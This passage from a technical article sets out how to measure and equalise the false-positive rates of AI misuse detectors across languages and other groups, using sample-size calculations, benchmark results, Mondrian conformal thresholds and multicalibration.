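| Usual false-positive rate | Inputs per group to detect a doubled rate | Inputs per group to detect a rate 50% higher |
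|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 800 |
| 1% | about 2,300 | about 9,000 |
| 0.1% | about 23,000 | about 90,000 |

Even when a detector flags no benign inputs, it takes a fairly large sample to show that its false-positive rate is low. If none of $n$ benign inputs are flagged, the upper Wilson limit on that rate is $3.84/(n+3.84)$. Bringing the limit below 1% takes about 380 inputs, and below 0.1% about 3,840. Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee has its own minimum sample size.

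### Translated text or native text

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For one set, native speakers wrote clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts about local topics. The other set contains requests for content about things people should not do in each country. Professional translators put these requests into the local languages. Annotators reached no clear majority on some of them, which the benchmark labels "sensitive" and counts as safe. The table gives average false-positive rates for three guard models and Google's commercial service, Model Armor.

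| Detector | Local topics, English | Local topics, native text | Content requests, English | Content requests, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, larger Qwen version | 0.8% | 3.8% | 49.6% | 60.7% |
| X-Guard | 0.8% | 4.4% | 25.0% | 20.2% |
| LionGuard-2 | 5.0% | 11.9% | 42.6% | 37.6% |
| Model Armor | 2.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 17.6% |

PolyGuard's rate in the local languages rises from 3.8% in one set to 60.7% in the other. Translation can't be the main reason, because the English rate rises almost as much. The content requests are closer to real harm, and people disagree about many of them. X-Guard and LionGuard-2 both flag local languages more often than English in one set and less often in the other.

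Translated prompts keep the same content across languages, so a company can compare each prompt with its own translation, as *SITO* does for English and Ukrainian using McNemar's test. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 200 harmless prompts only in Ukrainian and 2 only in English. The test uses only these 12 prompts, because the other 188 had the same result in both languages. If language made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to be flagged only in Ukrainian or only in English, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

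Poor translations can distort comparisons between languages. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompt pairs for Zhang and colleagues and found notable faults in 11%, although the dataset's creators had described it as natively translated. Of 30 prompts examined for cultural fit, 12 had a mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or US social security numbers. Native text gives a better idea of what users experience, but a difference between two native sets may only mean that one contains harder prompts.

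Benign labels can also be wrong in some languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) created prompts labeled benign by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts with safe alternatives. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because the altered prompt still seemed harmful. If a detector flagged 30% of the prompts labeled benign, its actual false-positive rate could be from zero to 46%, depending on how many of the flagged prompts had disputed labels.

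### Hard prompts or ordinary traffic

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe's false-positive rate was 1.8% on general instructions in their test, 15% on a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and 26% on benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones.

Hard benign prompts help find weaknesses, but estimating how often users get flagged requires a random sample of real traffic. Hand-picked safe examples can be too easy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), one setup of Llama 4 flagged 30.9% of posts chosen as safe but 49.2% of random posts. Human annotators flagged only 2.4% of the random posts, so the model's false-positive rate on them was at least 48%, even if it caught every harmful post.

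A company that knows what share of a group's benign prompts are hard can estimate the group's false-positive rate by taking a weighted average of the rates from the two kinds of test. With the Gemini probe's rates of 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 6.7% on hard ones, the group's rate would be 0.8% if 2% of its benign prompts were hard, and 3.7% if 50% were. This assumes that the test prompts resemble the group's own.

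### Counting prompts or users

Suppose 100 users send 20 benign prompts each and the detector flags 40 of the 2,000, a false-positive rate of 2% per prompt. If the flags fall on 40 different people, 40% of users are flagged at least once, but if they all fall on two security researchers, only 2% of users are. The rate per prompt reflects the review workload, while the share of users affected matters more when repeated flags can lead to extra checks or a ban.

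The unit also affects the confidence interval. Treating all 2,000 prompts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 1.5% to 2.7%, which is far too narrow if two people account for every flag. With $m$ prompts per user and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of one user's prompts, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 2,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 690. A permutation test should therefore shuffle whole users between groups.

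### Flag rates in unlabelled traffic

A company can easily count how many inputs its detector flags in each group, but that count includes correctly flagged misuse. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is misuse, the catch rate is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the flag rate is

$$q=\pi r+(1-\pi)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{q-\pi r}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a group's 100,000 inputs, or 1%. If 0.5% of the inputs are misuse and the detector catches 80% of them, 400 of the flags are correct. The other 600 fall on the 99,500 benign inputs, so the false-positive rate is 0.6%, lower than the 1% flag rate. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which uses the same formula to study errors in AI-generated labels, gives a real example. A model that looked for remote jobs flagged 16 of 60 remote postings and 10 of 3,502 others, so its flag rate was 0.7% and its false-positive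 rate was 0.3%.

Groups with the same flag rate can therefore have very different false-positive rates. In each row below, the detector flags 1% of all traffic.

| Misuse share | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.20% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.60% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 0.80% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.96% |

It is just as easy to mistake a difference in flag rates for a difference in false-positive rates. If a detector had a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a catch rate of 80% in both groups, a group with 2% misuse would have a flag rate of 2.2%, more than double that of a group with 0.5% misuse, even though harmless users in the two groups would be equally likely to be flagged.

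Companies rarely know the misuse share. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies to AI systems that check other AI systems' work, recovers it from the flag rate as

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

But this requires the false-positive rate $f$, which is unknown here, and a small error in it can greatly change the estimate. With a flag rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, raising $f$ from 0.6% to 0.9% lowers the estimated misuse share from 0.5% to 0.13%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives account for most of the error when violations are rare. If a detector flags nothing, as the word list did on romanised Hindi, no correction can recover the misuse share.

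Reviewing a random sample of the flagged inputs is more practical. If a share $d$ of the sample is benign, the false-positive rate is $qd/(1-\pi)$. The misuse share $\pi$ hardly affects this estimate as long as it is small. In the example, reviewers who found 120 benign inputs among 200 flagged ones would estimate a rate of 0.6%, with an interval of about 0.53% to 0.67%. Matching this precision with randomly chosen benign inputs would take about 50,000 of them. Reviewers need to know the group's language or field. They also need a clear policy, because expert review of false positives typically turns up borderline material, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*. Estimating the catch rate still requires a separate sample of misuse, including cases that the detector missed.

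## A separate threshold for each group: Mondrian conformal prediction

If a detector flags harmless Swahili prompts three times as often as harmless English ones, the company can give Swahili a higher threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold using a ranked list of the detector's scores on harmless Swahili prompts. As long as new harmless prompts resemble the ones on the list, the false-positive rate in Swahili will on average be no higher than the target, even if the detector's scores are poor. Mondrian conformal prediction repeats this procedure for every group. For a 1% target, it needs at least 99 harmless examples per group, and it doesn't limit how much misuse the detector misses.

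### Choosing a threshold from ranked scores

For one group and a target rate $\alpha$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training the detector and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Collect $n$ benign inputs from the group that played no part in training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold.
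4. Flag a new input from the group if its score is above the threshold.

With 500 benign Swahili prompts and a 1% target, $501 \times 0.99$ is 495.99, so $k$ is 496 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score. Only four of the 500 prompts, or 0.8%, score above it. The small margin below 1% makes up for having fitted the threshold to these prompts. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score on the list is high enough to be the threshold, and the detector must let through everything in that group.

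The phishing filter in *ConformalGuard* uses an equivalent calculation. For a new email with score $s$, it computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ge s}{n+1},$$

and flags the email if $p\le\alpha$. This makes it easy to run several thresholds from one calibration set. Emails with $p$ above 0.10 go straight through, while lower values send them to an analyst, then to a specialist, and at 0.005 or below to automatic blocking. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails reach an analyst or anything stricter, and at most 0.5% get blocked.

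### Why the false-positive rate stays within the target

The proof assumes only that the random inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*), and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. In practice, if someone shuffled the new benign prompt in with the $n$ calibration prompts, no one could tell from their scores which one was new.

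Now rank all $n+1$ scores together, assuming for the moment that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions. The detector flags it only if at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that it has to take one of the top $n+1-k$ positions. So

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{benign},g)=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only lower this probability, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger a flag.

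The argument holds however the detector works. Even a detector that gave random scores would meet the false-positive target, but it would catch only about 1% of misuse.

Exchangeability is easier to satisfy than it may sound. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, a method for stopping multi-turn attacks, point out that only whole conversations need to be exchangeable with one another, even though the turns within each one don't come in random order. Exchangeability also fails when 99 calibration prompts come from ten people and the new prompt comes from an eleventh. Sampling one prompt from each of 99 randomly chosen users fixes this, but the guarantee then gives every user equal weight, however many prompts they send.

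### Cells defined by inputs and labels

Mondrian conformal prediction is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided canvases into rectangles. A fixed function assigns each input-label pair to exactly one cell, and the method calibrates each cell separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee for any such partition by applying the rank argument within each cell. To control false positives by language, the method uses the cells "benign and English", "benign and Swahili" and so on.

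A company could also calibrate the cells that contain misuse. *Conf-Guard*, by Zhang and colleagues, calibrates on malicious conversations without splitting them into groups. If new attacks are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, the system stops at least a chosen share of them in time. But this guarantee doesn't limit false positives, and stopping every conversation at the start would satisfy it. Exchangeability is also less plausible for attacks, because attackers may change their methods once they learn what gets blocked.

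With both kinds of cell, each group has two thresholds, one that limits false positives and one that limits misses. In the overlapping group D from the earlier example, limiting false positives to 1% requires a threshold of 3.83, but catching 95% of misuse requires one of about 0.86. About 73% of benign inputs and 86% of misuse would score between the two. The company would have to review these inputs some other way or accept more errors of one kind. In the reference group A, the two thresholds almost coincide, at 2.33 and 2.36. A wide gap like D's is therefore a useful warning that a group needs a better detector.

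### How many benign examples each group needs

The threshold exists only if $k\le n$, which requires $n\ge 1/\alpha-1$. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 benign examples in every group, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With only 99 examples, the threshold for the 1% target is the highest benign score in the group's sample.

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one and uses the resulting threshold. With continuous scores and independent inputs, the group's true false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. For example, with 99 calibration examples, the true rate exceeds 2% only if all 99 scores fall outside the top 2% of benign scores, which has a probability of $0.98^{99}$, or 13.5%.

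Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with high probability. The company picks a lower nominal target, so that the chance of the true rate exceeding 1% is at most, say, 5%. The table compares the two versions for a 1% target.

| Benign examples in the group | Standard threshold | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 2% | Average rate in the 95%-confidence version |
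|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 1.0 points | 13.5% | Not possible |
| 299 | Third-highest | 0.6 points | 6.1% | 0.33% |
| 999 | Tenth-highest | 0.3 points | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest | 0.1 points | Under 0.1% | 0.84% |

Even with 999 examples, the standard threshold leaves a 46% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 1%, although usually not by much. The stricter version needs at least 299 examples, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. It also catches less misuse. In group A, lowering the average false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the catch rate from 95% to 92%.

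The number of groups also matters. If a company calibrates thresholds for 50 languages with 99 examples each, it should expect about seven languages to have true false-positive rates above 2%. To be 95% confident that all 50 rates are at or below 1%, it can split the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the languages (the Bonferroni correction). Each language then needs 688 examples, or 34,400 in total.

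Finer divisions quickly increase the number of labelled examples needed. Crossing 50 languages with five fields and four product surfaces gives 1,000 cells, which need at least 99,000 labelled benign examples for a 1% target and 999,000 for 0.1%. Random sampling would take far more, since getting 99 examples from a cell with 0.01% of the traffic takes about 990,000 inputs on average. With the minimum of 99 per cell, about 135 of the 1,000 cells would still have actual false-positive rates above 2%.

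Labelling errors matter most in small sets. If 1% of the inputs labelled benign are really misuse, a set of 99 has a 63% chance of containing at least one mislabelled input. If that input scores higher than every benign input, its score becomes the threshold, and the detector will miss most of the misuse in that group. The false-positive rate stays low, so anyone checking only that rate would not notice the missed misuse.

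A company can avoid most of the labelling by calibrating on a random sample of all the group's traffic. The guarantee then applies to the total flag rate. If misuse makes up a share $\pi$ of the traffic, the average false-positive rate is at most $\alpha/(1-\pi)$, which is barely above $\alpha$ when misuse is rare. But the target $\alpha$ has to be well above the misuse share. If 0.5% of traffic is misuse and the detector may flag only 0.1% of all traffic, it can catch no more than a fifth of the misuse.

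### Merging and shrinking small groups

Some groups will never have 99 benign examples. The simplest solution is to merge them. Three languages with 40 examples each have 120 together, enough for a 1% target, but the guarantee then covers only their combined rate. If they have equal traffic, two could have no false positives while the third has a rate of 3%. The company also has to decide which languages to merge without looking at the calibration scores, for example by using separate data. Otherwise it could choose a grouping that gave a convenient threshold, and the rank argument would no longer hold.

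In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange groups in a tree. They studied models that answer multiple-choice questions or abstain when unsure, with a limit on the share of wrong answers. Each question uses the threshold of its narrowest group, such as hard questions in one subject, and falls back to a broader group if the narrow one has no valid threshold or rejects the question. The method removes groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples and applies a Bonferroni correction across the rest.

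The questions that reach a broader group are harder than average, because the easy ones have already been answered in narrower groups. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each broader group only on the questions that reach it. Similarly, if small languages share a fallback threshold in a misuse detector, it should be calibrated on benign prompts in those languages, because a threshold calibrated on all traffic would mostly reflect English.

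On one of the two benchmarks, two of the three models never exceeded the error limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder benchmark, the same two models either abstained from every question or still sometimes exceeded the limit. Guaranteeing an error limit for every small group can therefore leave a system allowed to do very little.

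Shrinkage is a less drastic compromise, in which the company sets a small group's threshold to a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the pooled one, with more weight on the group's own estimate as its data grow. If the group's estimate is 3.2 and has a weight of one third, and the pooled threshold is 2.4, the result is about 2.67. This makes the threshold less erratic, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the pooled threshold may be far too low for the group.

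Another option is to keep one threshold and guarantee a limit on the average false-positive rate across groups, using weights chosen in advance. The weights give rare groups more influence than they have in ordinary traffic, where large groups dominate the overall rate. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) develops this approach for image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Applied to groups A and B from the first worked example, with equal weights and a 1% target, it would put the threshold at about 2.65. The false-positive rate would be 0.4% in A and 1.6% in B. B's rate would be lower than the 3.4% it had under A's threshold, but still four times A's.

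### When the group itself is a guess

A detector usually has to infer a prompt's language. The guarantee still holds, because any fixed function of the input can assign prompts to cells, including a language identifier. But the guarantee then covers prompts that the identifier labels as Swahili, which may differ from the prompts that people wrote in Swahili. The company also has to use the same identifier for calibration and in deployment. If it grouped calibration prompts by human labels and live traffic by machine labels, each cell's calibration prompts would differ from its live prompts.

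Language-identification errors can hide a high false-positive rate in a small language. Suppose an identifier labels 1,000 benign prompts as Indonesian, but 100 of them are in Javanese. A 1% false-positive rate means ten flags, and if all ten fall on the Javanese prompts, the rate for those prompts is 10%. In general, if a language supplies a share $q$ of a cell's benign inputs, its false-positive rate within that cell could be as high as $\alpha/q$.

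The language identifier can also miss some of a group's prompts, which raises the group's false-positive rate if those prompts are then held to a lower threshold. Suppose it recognises 80% of Swahili prompts and labels the rest English. If the Swahili threshold flags 1% of the prompts it recognises and the lower English threshold flags 6% of the rest, the true rate for Swahili is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. Short prompts and prompts full of code or names are probably the hardest to identify.

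Messages that mix languages don't fit in any single-language cell. A company can put them in a separate cell, along with prompts whose language the identifier can't determine with confidence, and calibrate that cell like any other. That would control the cell's false positives, but it wouldn't make the detector useful on mixed-language messages, given that Li, Yang and colleagues found probes performing near chance on code-switched requests.

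### A large test in 51 languages

The closest large test of per-language thresholds concerns intent classification, not misuse. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, from the public dataset MASSIVE. They sent the requests to three commercial interfaces that answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. The options were 59 things the user might want, such as setting an alarm. The system acted on the top option automatically if its probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise passed the request to a person.

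OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer. A high score helps the user here, whereas in a misuse detector it leads to a flag, but both cases raise the question of whether each group needs its own threshold.

All three interfaces handled requests in English more often than requests in any of the other 50 languages, and for 44 to 47 of those languages the difference was too large to be chance. This is partly because the models were usually less accurate outside English. But even among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English ones were handled more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

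| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests handled at 0.9 | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili requests handled at 0.9 | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Javanese requests handled at 0.9 | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| English lead over the average language, own thresholds | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| Swahili requests handled at 0.9 after translation | 58% | 72% | 76% |
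| English lead after translation, own thresholds | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

Checking calibration alone would not have revealed the problem in gpt-6-luna, because the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy in every other language was within 1.8 points of the gap in English.

Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, fitted so that at most 5% of the automatically handled requests would be wrong. They fitted the thresholds on half of the requests and tested them on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits. English still led the average language by 17 to 19 points. In many languages, the models' confidence was a worse guide to whether an answer was right, and moving a threshold can't fix that, just as it can't separate overlapping scores in a misuse detector.

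The fitted thresholds were also unreliable. The error rate on new requests exceeded 5% in about half of all combinations of language and split, as one would expect from thresholds tuned to hit their target exactly, with no margin for chance.

#### Conformal sets for each language

In a smaller analysis of gpt-6-luna, the researchers tried per-language conformal prediction on 150 other requests per language, with the method from *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. For each request, the method returns a set of intents that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The system acts automatically only when the set contains one intent.

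With one pooled threshold, the prediction sets included the correct intent less than 90% of the time in 16 of the 51 languages, and Khmer was lowest at 84%. With a separate threshold for each language, coverage averaged at least 91% in every language. But the system could act on 56% of English requests, 7% of Swahili ones and 5% of Javanese ones, because most sets in the languages where the model was weaker contained several intents. The gap between English and the lowest language in the share of requests the system could act on grew from 30 points to 51.

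Some of this came from gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimals. With another way of scoring the options, the lead grew only from 30 points to 35. Either way, service became less equal when reliability was equalized. A similar trade-off arises if a misuse detector's false-positive rate is held equal across groups but it ranks inputs better in some groups than in others.

#### How many labels certification takes

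To get a threshold with a statistical guarantee, Yao and colleagues tested candidates from 0.99 downwards and stopped at the first one that failed. A certified threshold has an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Passing the test at 0.99 requires at least 45 automatically handled requests, even if none of them is an error, because the chance of seeing no errors in 45 requests at a 5% error rate is $0.95^{45}$, or just under 10%. The table gives the share of combinations of language and random split in which this procedure certified a threshold.

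| Labelled requests per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

The procedure was least likely to certify a threshold for the languages that most needed a reliable one. With 500 labels and Perplexity's model, it certified a threshold for English in every split but for Khmer in only 12%. When certification fails for a language, every request in that language goes to a person.

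These numbers don't carry over directly to misuse detection. The 5% limit applies to errors among handled requests, so only confident answers count towards the sample, whereas every benign input helps calibrate a false-positive rate. But a 5% target is much looser than the 1% or 0.1% that companies want from a misuse detector.

#### Translating into English instead

Yao and colleagues also had a small language model translate all 50,000 non-English requests into English. At the fixed threshold of 0.9, English's lead among requests answered correctly in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With thresholds fitted to the 5% error limit, translation clearly narrowed the lead for the Microsoft and Perplexity models, but the change for gpt-6-luna could have been due to chance. At the 0.9 threshold, all three models handled translated Khmer requests least often.

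MASSIVE's non-English versions were translated from English, so translating them back could recover the original requests. About 18% of the translations matched the English request, but excluding them made little difference. In a separate test with 622 requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages, the models handled human English translations 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals. The way MASSIVE was made therefore doesn't fully explain English's advantage.

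Translation helps because it changes the scores, while a new threshold changes only the cut-off. Training can also change the scores. With a small classifier trained on all 51 languages, English led by only 1.8 points, though the classifier got up to 13.9% of the requests it handled wrong. For misuse detection, translation would add cost and delay to every non-English prompt, and a translator could soften a threat or make a harmless idiom sound threatening. Translation still seems worth testing in languages where the detector is poor at separating misuse from harmless use and labelled examples are scarce.

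### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibrating a threshold only on benign inputs limits false positives but doesn't control how much misuse the detector catches. *ConformalGuard* calibrated three phishing classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Compared with an ordinary tuned threshold, this lowered Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and its catch rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but its catch rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

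GPT-4o did so badly because it returned only ten different scores. Many legitimate emails shared the same score, so the threshold had to put them all on the same side, and the nearest permitted false-positive rate was far below 1%. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and a catch rate of 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 different scores was almost unaffected. Guard models that return only "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" are even more limited, since they allow only two thresholds.

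The guarantee also does not cover smaller groups inside a cell, such as nurses who write in Swahili. Adding a cell for them would help, but people belong to many such groups at once. Methods for overlapping groups address this problem.

No method can usefully extend the guarantee to every individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a guarantee that holds for each possible input, however the data are distributed, is no more informative than a random guess. A misuse detector with a 1% target would flag any given attack at most 1% of the time, because the calibration data can never rule out that a particular text is harmless and the method would therefore have to protect every text.

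Changes in traffic are the most common practical threat. Separate thresholds still work when the mix of groups shifts. If group B grew from 5% to 50% of benign traffic, a single threshold set for a 1% overall false-positive rate would produce a rate of about 2%, while separate thresholds would keep both groups at 1%. But a change within a group breaks exchangeability. According to *ConformalGuard*, the false-positive rate can then rise to $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the new benign traffic differs from the old. If 3% of a group's benign prompts concern a new disease outbreak and the detector flags all of them, the group's rate rises from 1% to almost 4%.

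Reweighting the calibration data can correct for some changes. If security questions grow from 5% to 20% of a group's benign prompts, each security question in the calibration set gets a weight of 4 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.84. This makes the threshold less precise, because 1,000 prompts with these weights carry about as much information as 680 equally weighted ones. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, note that the guarantee is exact only when the true weights are known, and otherwise depends on how good the estimates are. Their method, which they tested on predicting the properties of molecules, limits the size of the weights and can leave out inputs unlike anything in the calibration data. The company has to collect new examples of those inputs, because the calibration set has none to reweight.

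Updating the detector also invalidates its thresholds, even if the traffic stays the same, because the old scores no longer apply. The company has to score a fresh set of benign inputs in every group before it deploys the new version. With 1,000 groups, each update could require 99,000 new examples.

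## Overlapping groups: multicalibration and group-wise quantiles

A nurse who asks about morphine doses in Swahili, through a hospital app built on a model's API, belongs to three groups: Swahili speakers, people asking about medicine and API users. If each group has its own threshold, the company needs a rule for choosing hers. Multicalibration, the best-known method for overlapping groups, corrects the detector's scores so that they match the observed frequency of misuse in every group, but it does not equalise false-positive rates. To limit false positives in all three groups, the company can instead set her threshold by adding up a term for each group she belongs to.

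Mondrian conformal prediction could handle the nurse's case by treating every combination of language, field and surface as a separate cell, but few companies could label enough benign prompts for a thousand cells. A rule that needs fewer labels is to calibrate one threshold for each group and use the highest that applies. With thresholds of 2.9 for Swahili, 2.7 for medicine and 2.3 for the API, the nurse gets 2.9. A higher threshold can only reduce flags, so every group's false-positive rate stays within its target. But many API users now have thresholds well above 2.3, which pushes the API's false-positive rate below the 1% target and lets through misuse that the company could have caught without exceeding it.

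### Calibration in every group

A score can be perfectly calibrated for a group and still disadvantage some of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the score is calibrated for the community but hurts the members who would repay. The paper's solution is to require calibration in each of a large collection of groups, which can overlap or be subgroups of one another.

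For a misuse detector, let $Y$ be 1 for misuse and 0 for a benign input, and let $f(X)$ be the score, now read as a probability. The average error in group $g$ among inputs with score $v$ is

$$\Delta_{v,g}=E[\,Y-f(X)\mid f(X)=v,\;X\in g\,].$$

The score is multicalibrated if this error is close to zero for every group and every score value. Among Swahili prompts with a score of 0.3, about 30% should be misuse, and the same should hold among medical prompts and among API prompts. Newer work usually averages the squared errors over score values and allows more error in small groups:

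$$\sum_v P(f(X)=v\mid g)\,\Delta_{v,g}^2\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{P(g)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error and $P(g)$ is the group's share of all inputs. A group can be any set of inputs that a program can identify, such as "Swahili prompts over 1,000 tokens that mention a drug". The company does not need to know in advance which groups the detector performs poorly on, but it must include them in the collection.

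### The correction algorithm

The standard algorithm starts from the detector's existing scores and a labelled calibration set:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every combination of group and score value, multiply the squared average error by the combination's share of all inputs.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift its scores by the average error. Round again.
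4. Repeat until every group is within the permitted error.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 calibration inputs are Swahili prompts with a score of 0.3, and only 50 of those 500 are misuse. The observed frequency is 0.1, so the average error is −0.2 and the algorithm lowers all 500 scores to 0.1. Some of these prompts are also medical. If medical prompts with a score of 0.1 were calibrated before, adding these prompts may make that group miscalibrated, and the algorithm will then have to correct its scores in a later round.

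Such corrections eventually stop, because each shift reduces the mean squared error between scores and labels (the Brier score), which can't fall below zero. The reduction is the combination's share of inputs times its squared average error, which here is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002. As long as some group exceeds the permitted error, correcting at least one of its score values will reduce the mean squared error by a worthwhile amount. After allowing for rounding, the algorithm stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, according to *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024). With $\alpha$ = 0.01 that limit is 40,000 rounds, but a closely related algorithm, described below, averaged 11 to 46 rounds in published tests.

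Multicalibration therefore barely reduces accuracy, at least as measured by squared error. The number of labelled examples it requires is a bigger obstacle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on this number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 45. The problem is worse when misuse is rare. If one input in 10,000 is misuse, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten misuse attempts, far too few to correct high scores in dozens of groups. A company would have to label extra high-scoring inputs and weight them so that the sample still represents its traffic.

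### Tests on language-model scores

Most tests of multicalibration on language models use scores for whether an answer is correct, not whether a request is harmful. Detommaso and colleagues took scores from four models on several question-answering datasets. Each score was the probability that a model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether an answer was correct. The researchers grouped questions by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics.

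In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) scored individual claims in generated biographies of 8,541 people. They formed 77 overlapping groups from personal attributes and pairs of attributes.

The most recent of these studies, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026), also covers harmful text. In the first test, Qwen3-8B scored its own answers to four sets of questions, with groups based on topic. In the second, it scored whether stored responses in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, were unsafe. The second test had 15,461 human-labelled examples after filtering.

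The table shows the typical gap between the score and the observed frequency, in percentage points. Each figure is the square root of a published squared calibration error.

| Study | What the score predicts | Original score | Corrected without groups | Corrected with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues | Correct answers, law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Detommaso and colleagues | Correct answers, medicine | 25 | 8 | 8 |
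| Detommaso and colleagues | Correct answers, security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
| Detommaso and colleagues | Correct answers, miscellaneous | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Liu and Wu | Correct claims, worst of 77 groups | 65 | 28 | 12 |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Correct answers, worst of 39 topics | 62 | 25 | 18 |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Unsafe responses, worst topic | 74 | Not reported | 26 |

In law and medicine, nearly all the improvement came from ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups. Accounting for groups helped much more with the worst-treated group of biographies. Those figures are for Llama 2 with one way of scoring claims, but Liu and Wu found the same pattern with Mistral and with two other scores. The gaps for the worst group are partly due to chance, as is the highest false-positive rate when many languages are compared.

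The basic algorithm can also overfit. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Detommaso and colleagues found that its mean squared error was 0.252, compared with 0.230 for a method without groups. They reduced it to 0.225 by correcting larger sets of inputs at a time and stopping once the error on held-out data no longer fell. Liu and Wu got their best results from a simpler method, logistic regression on the original score and group memberships, which cut the worst-group gap in the table to 8 points.

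#### Errors that cancel within a topic

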